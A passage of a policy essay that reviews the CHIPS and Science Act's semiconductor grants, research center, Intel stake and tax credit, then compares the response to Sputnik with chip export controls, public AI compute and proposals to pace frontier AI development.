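Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, canceled the award in August 2025. In a letter to Natcast's chief executive, Lutnick (2025) wrote that the previous administration had broken federal law by establishing the organization. The Justice Department had concluded that a corporation could not act as a government agency unless Congress specifically allowed it. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department had earlier suggested informally that the arrangement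 was legal. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed in September.

The Commerce Department now plans to run the center itself and issued a new charter in April 2026. A month later it had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the NSF, all of which are supposed to take part. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, concludes that the change wasted at least two years of planning and $64.1 million.

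Altogether, the department has canceled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion fund for chip research and has spent $507 million, about 5% of the fund. It has since promised $900 million to three companies in return for shares. Former officials told Zhang that Lutnick wanted projects that would produce results before Trump's term ended. One of them contrasted this with building "an enduring institution for many decades".

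NASA and DARPA have both lasted 68 years. The Senate's draft budget for 2027 gives NASA $24.9 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Unlike Natcast, NASA started as an agency established by law, with thousands of experienced staff from its predecessor. Natcast had to recruit its staff and members from scratch, and it had barely finished signing its agreements when a hostile administration took office.

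DARPA's history is a reason not to judge the semiconductor center too early. The agency lost most of its original space work to NASA and the armed services within about two years and survived by taking on other work. The center could also recover, but companies that spent years helping to plan the first version may not want to start again.

### Grants and factories

The factory program has gone better. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO. The early awards went mainly to the most advanced chips, with about 59% of the money for processors and other logic chips and 20% for memory. The first final award came in September 2024, 25 months after Biden signed the act. By January 2025, twelve companies had signed preliminary agreements but had not received a final award, and only two of them had received one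 by mid-July 2026.

Companies receive their grants in stages as they finish buildings, install equipment and begin production. The department had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42% of the grants awarded by then. Intel had received $7.9 billion of this, under special terms. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of their awards. They had completed 24 milestones, all by their contractual deadlines, and had 125 left.

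Most of the plants are behind schedule. Each award in the table is the maximum amount for all of a company's American projects, and TSMC's includes loans. Most of the figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

| Company and fab | Award | First planned start | Later planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, first fab | $11.6 billion | 2024 | 2025 |
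| TSMC, Phoenix, second fab | (same award) | 2026 | 2027 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | $4.7 billion | 2024 | 2026 |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | $7.9 billion | 2026 | 2030 |
| Micron, Clay, New York | $6.4 billion | 2028 | 2030 |

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, blamed the delay at its first fab on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. Unions objected when it tried to bring in workers from Taiwan, and the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023. TSMC put off the second fab partly because it did not know how much federal money it would get, then brought the date forward because of "AI-related demand from our customers". Intel delayed its Ohio fab because it lacked customers.

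Micron, which makes memory chips, began work in New York in January 2026 after a long review of its plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetland. GAO describes an unnamed company, which sounds very much like Micron, that postponed two projects by two years to add a faster one elsewhere.

When the law passed, the United States had practically none of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that its share would reach 28% by 2032. TSMC's first Arizona fab has already raised the share above zero, but most of the increase depends on fabs still under construction, so it is too early to say whether the country will reach 28%.

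### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's grants into shares. The government received a 9.9% stake, then worth $8.9 billion, and became Intel's largest shareholder. In return it agreed to release $5.7 billion that it had not yet paid from Intel's factory grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to supply the military with chips.

The agreement also removed Intel's remaining construction milestones. The company only had to show that it had spent at least the value of the factory grant on eligible costs, and the Commerce Department found that it already had. The department therefore considers all of Intel's funded projects complete, including the fab in Ohio that may not open until 2030. Intel said in July 2025 that it might cancel that fab if it could not find more customers, but construction was continuing in June 2026.

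Taxpayers now have the kind of stake in Intel that Bernie Sanders had wanted. But to get it, the government gave up its best means of making Intel build factories, because it has none of the factory grant left to withhold. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business. That discourages Intel from selling its factories but doesn't require it to build new ones.

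### What companies would have built anyway

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, before Congress had authorized any subsidies, and Samsung announced its Taylor fab in November 2021, before Congress had funded them. The law may still have influenced companies' decisions, because they could anticipate it. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies had begun hiring in anticipation of subsidies by June 2021, when the Senate passed USICA. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in New York the following month but reportedly waited for the law before submitting its construction plans.

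The grants are harder to credit for investments that companies added later. In 2025 TSMC and Micron raised their planned investments so much that their awards fell below 4% of the total. A subsidy that small is unlikely to determine where a company builds, while the far larger Section 48D tax credit is much more likely to. Trump argues that tariffs work better than grants. Demand has also soared, with worldwide chip sales 79% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. Crane (2026), in *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level*, attributes the current investment wave in Texas to AI and national security.

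The Commerce Department's selection process does not establish whether the large fabs needed the subsidy. GAO lists six criteria for choosing among them, and need for the subsidy is not one of them, although it is a criterion for suppliers of materials and equipment.

The law probably brought some fabs to the United States that companies would otherwise have built in Asia, and got others started earlier. How quickly they open now seems to depend more on customers than on federal awards, since TSMC and Intel both won very large awards, but TSMC sped up construction while Intel slowed down. NASA's effect is easier to identify because it was the only buyer of Moon rockets in the 1960s.

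## What the comparison implies for AI computing power

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chip shortages that members of Congress had complained about mostly affected carmakers. AI companies have since become some of the chip industry's most important customers, and in January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment."

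### Which parts of AI compute the law covers

An AI processor needs very fast memory beside it, packaging that joins the two into one unit, a server to hold it, and a data center to power and cool it. The law supports only some of these.

| Part of AI compute | Where companies mostly make or build it | Support under the 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | United States | Research money, no tax credit |
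| Processors | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona | Grants and Section 48D credit |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Grants and Section 48D credit |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Grants, Section 48D credit and research money |
| Servers | Taiwan and Mexico | None |
| American companies' data centers | United States | None |

Packaging is a weak point. In October 2025 Nvidia, which designs most AI processors, announced that TSMC had made the first wafer of its Blackwell chips in Arizona, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Of the 49 projects with federal grants, GAO counts 33 that make chips and only nine that assemble, test or package them. The Commerce Department awarded $100 million each to three packaging research projects in January 2025 but has since canceled or paused its awards under that program.

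Tariff policy also shows how much AI hardware still comes from abroad. A 25% tariff on semiconductors exempts American data centers (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) puts the cost of ending the exemption at about $180 billion a year. CCIA, a lobby for technology companies, has an interest in a high figure, but the exemption would have little purpose if data centers could buy what they need at home.

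### DeepSeek and the second Sputnik moment

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for the model underneath R1 had used about 2,000 Nvidia chips and cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on January 26. The next day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

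DeepSeek's achievement fits the term "Sputnik moment" better than anything that happened while Congress was writing the 2022 law. It was a single, sudden achievement by a rival that many Americans had thought was further behind. But the Soviet Union reached orbit first, while DeepSeek only nearly caught up with an American company. DeepSeek then published much of its method, which Americans could copy.

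The economist Alex Tabarrok compared the American responses to Sputnik and DeepSeek in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*. After Sputnik, the United States adopted the measures of 1958, admitted more foreign talent, and kept lowering tariffs. After DeepSeek, Trump proposed deep cuts to the NSF and a cut of nearly 40% to the National Institutes of Health, foreign scientists began leaving or staying away, and tariffs reached their highest level since the Great Depression. Tabarrok concluded that DeepSeek had "sparked defensiveness and retreat".

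He was partly comparing what Congress did in 1958 with what a president proposed in 2025, and Congress later rejected most of the proposed NSF cut. He also conceded that some of these trends predated DeepSeek and that big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the federal government. The private response has been enormous, although such investment was already under way when R1 came out. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, the next day.

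The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a reply that attributes the weak public response to how little Americans stand to lose. According to the reply, China has no prospect of conquering the United States or destroying its political system, so the contest is about status, which Americans have apparently decided isn't worth a great sacrifice. That seems right about the public mood, since people feared nuclear war in 1957 and China's achievement in 2025 was an app they could put on their phones.

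### Subsidy

The Commerce Department has begun to use the law's research fund for AI. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries could receive $300 million to put optical connections beside AI processors, which would move data faster and use less energy. Kepler could get $245 million for a new kind of memory, and Multibeam $140 million for ways to stack and connect chips. The other four companies would share $189 million for low-energy processors, specialized materials and the detection of counterfeit parts. The department has yet to approve the final awards, and it will take a minority stake in each company.

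Cytera (2026) argues for this approach in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. He argues that the United States will never make every part of a chip itself, so it should pay for the bottlenecks and rely on allies such as Taiwan and Japan for the rest. Public money does the most good where a smaller company would otherwise bear the whole risk of going first. Shawn Kantor's view of the space race supports Cytera's argument, since Kantor expects wider benefits from developing new ideas than from speeding up old ones.

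The awards are less strategic than Cytera suggests, though. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan for the packaging program that Congress required. The department has also made preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing, more than twice the sum for these seven companies. Cytera praises the funding for avoiding permanent state ownership, but the government will own part of each of the seven.

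The sums are tiny compared with what the AI industry spends. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts this year's planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, most of it for data centers and their equipment. At that rate, the four companies spend $874 million in about ten hours and the law's entire $39 billion for factories in less than three weeks. After Sputnik, the government mostly paid for things that no private customer wanted, like Moon rockets. By the same reasoning, AI subsidies should go to things these companies need but aren't paying for.

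The Section 48D credit is harder to defend on those terms, because it goes to every qualifying fab, including those that AI companies' orders would have paid for anyway. It is also refundable, so a company can collect it in cash even if it owes no tax. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a data center subsidy and wants Congress to let it expire at the end of 2026. Data centers don't qualify for it, but it lowers the cost of making the chips they use. In *Comparing the Cost of IRA Energy Tax Credits to Expensing*, Michel argued for tax rules that encourage all types of investment instead of favoring one industry. An earlier Cato post, reprinted in the Washington Examiner as *Politics, not economics, motivates semiconductor subsidies*, also recommended more skilled immigration and freer trade, and noted that neither gives politicians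 a ribbon-cutting ceremony to attend.

Supporters of the credit reply that demand for chips gives companies a reason to build a fab somewhere, but not necessarily in the United States. Leddy reports that SEMI, the chip equipment and materials industry's association, points to incentives in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). The report also describes an article by Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, who wants the credit to last until 2032. Gelsinger cites flat screens as a warning. China made almost no liquid-crystal displays in 2004, but with heavy state support it had 72% of the world market by 2024. Samsung and LG gave up on these screens and moved to a more profitable type,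 but Chinese companies are now entering that market too.

Gelsinger has an interest in subsidies because he became chairman of xLight, a startup that later won a $150 million federal award. But he is right that a long-lasting credit attracts more new fabs than a brief one at a higher rate, because finding a site, getting permits and building take years. In 2025 Congress raised only the rate, which mainly rewards projects already under way. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* made the same point about an earlier draft.

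Some also want to widen the credit. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) proposes adding chip design. A bipartisan Senate bill would add the materials used in fabs, for which the United States depends heavily on China, according to *Bennet, Blackburn, Tillis, Coons Introduce Legislation to Bolster Domestic Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), from Senator Michael Bennet's office. This bill fits the argument about bottlenecks well.

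OpenAI went much further and asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centers, servers and parts for the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). A 35% credit on $740 billion of spending would cost $259 billion a year. That is an upper limit, because some of the spending is abroad or unrelated to AI, but even half that amount would be more than three times the law's $39 billion in grants. The credit would also pay companies for investments they are already making.

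### Export controls

In October 2022, two months after Biden signed the act, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The rules apply even to chips TSMC makes in Taiwan, because it uses American equipment and software. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for China, including the ones DeepSeek used, and the department banned those a year later. Policy has since gone back and forth. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip considerably more powerful than the rules then allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

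Some of the best evidence that the export controls hurt comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. China also can't easily make its own, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model on chips that were legal to export when Nvidia designed them, so R1 is weaker proof that the controls failed than people often suggest.

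Smuggling is a more serious objection. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of smuggling. But he told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believes it is happening, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

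Congress is considering Representative Bill Foster's Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track their chips. The industry opposes it, but Nvidia privately told Foster that tracking was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarized by Newsroom America. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that many Republicans have also signaled support for tighter controls.

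The United States and its allies tried something similar against the Soviet bloc. From 1949 to 1994 they coordinated their bans on selling it strategic goods through a committee called CoCom. The embargo was eight years old when Sputnik flew, but it had not stopped the Soviet Union from building rockets, which the government treated as a top priority and could make largely by itself.

The embargo probably did more harm to Soviet computing. Computers improved every few years and took a whole industry to produce, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union was copying an IBM design from 1964. CoCom's controls also failed at times. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba illegally sold machine tools to the Soviet navy for making quieter submarine propellers.

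AI chips are more like computers than rockets. They improve quickly, companies need huge numbers of them, and only a few suppliers can make the best ones. That is a reason to expect export controls to work better on AI than CoCom did on space. But China has a much stronger electronics industry than the Soviet Union had, and every sale Nvidia loses there gives Chinese chipmakers a customer.

### Computing power for researchers

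The NDEA paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and language teaching because the government thought the country had too few trained people. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give university researchers computing power they can't afford. Congress asked for the plan in the January 2021 defense bill that also authorized the chip grants. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, and the NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with computing time and other help from several agencies and companies.

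The strongest reason for public computing is independent research. If only AI companies can afford large experiments, outsiders have to rely on those companies for much of what they know about how the models work and fail. Students also need computing power to practice with, and many of the best will go straight to industry if that is where they can get it.

The task force asked for about $430 million a year, roughly one-thirtieth of the $12.5 billion that a program with the 1958 NDEA's share of GDP would have cost in 2022. With that budget, universities probably could not train anything close to the best models, though they could still study and test smaller ones.

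Processors also become outdated within a few years, while the people who went to college on NDEA loans used their education for decades. Providing computing time would be more like the NDEA if it came with fellowships. The money would have to be new, or other fields would lose funding, as they did when the TIP directorate grew. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research while expecting total research funding to fall.

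### Agreed pacing

All of these policies assume that the United States should go faster than China or slow China down. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

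Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies building the most capable models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

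Supporters of waiting argue that people need time to find out what a new system does before it helps design another. One objection is that China might not wait. The best openly available Chinese models are only months behind the American leaders, so a delay of two or three months for each generation could use up much of the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had a different objection. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

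How much a short delay matters depends on whether AI is a race that somebody can win. Featherston (2026), in *Tech Edge*, a CSIS guide to technology policy, argues that leadership doesn't depend on any single breakthrough. If so, a three-month delay is a small sacrifice for safety. But if AI systems can speed up their own development, a small lead might grow quickly, which would make both waiting and not waiting more dangerous. The missile gap is a reason to check how close the rival really is before using its progress as an argument against all restraint.

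The United States and the Soviet Union also attempted restraint in the years after Sputnik. In the summer of 1958, while Congress was creating NASA, American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how each side could detect the other's nuclear tests. The two countries and Britain stopped testing that autumn. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but in 1963 all three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. The rivals were able to agree on limits that each side could verify, so the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories were sensible to ask for tools first.

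### How much control over chips can achieve

Export controls and pacing agreements both become easier if computing power determines what a model can do, because large data centers are hard to hide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives reasons to doubt that computing power does. He writes that models have improved in recent years mainly through better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world. Outside estimates of the computing power used had usually been too high.

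Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number to define the models it covers. A rule with that threshold would miss some of the models it was meant for. The threshold is also fairly low by current standards. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform that many operations in three months at 40% of their top speed. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in a single year is more than four times that, although those chips went to many different buyers.

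By a rough estimate, a shortage of chips would hold a country back by months rather than decades. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. If a country has *k* times less computing power than its rival but equally good algorithms, it can match the rival's current model after about ln *k* / ln 6 years. That takes about five months with half the computing power and fifteen months with a tenth of it. The rival keeps improving in the meantime, so the gap may never close.

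The estimate probably understates how much chips matter. Researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with fewer chips can also run fewer copies of a model. Export controls can therefore limit how widely China uses AI even if they only briefly delay its best models.

The difficulty is greater for a pacing agreement, because a fixed limit on training would weaken every year. If countries agreed on a limit of 10^26 operations and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then two years later a company could stay within the limit and train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations on the day they signed. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or, as the title of Kaplan's article suggests, measure what the models can do.
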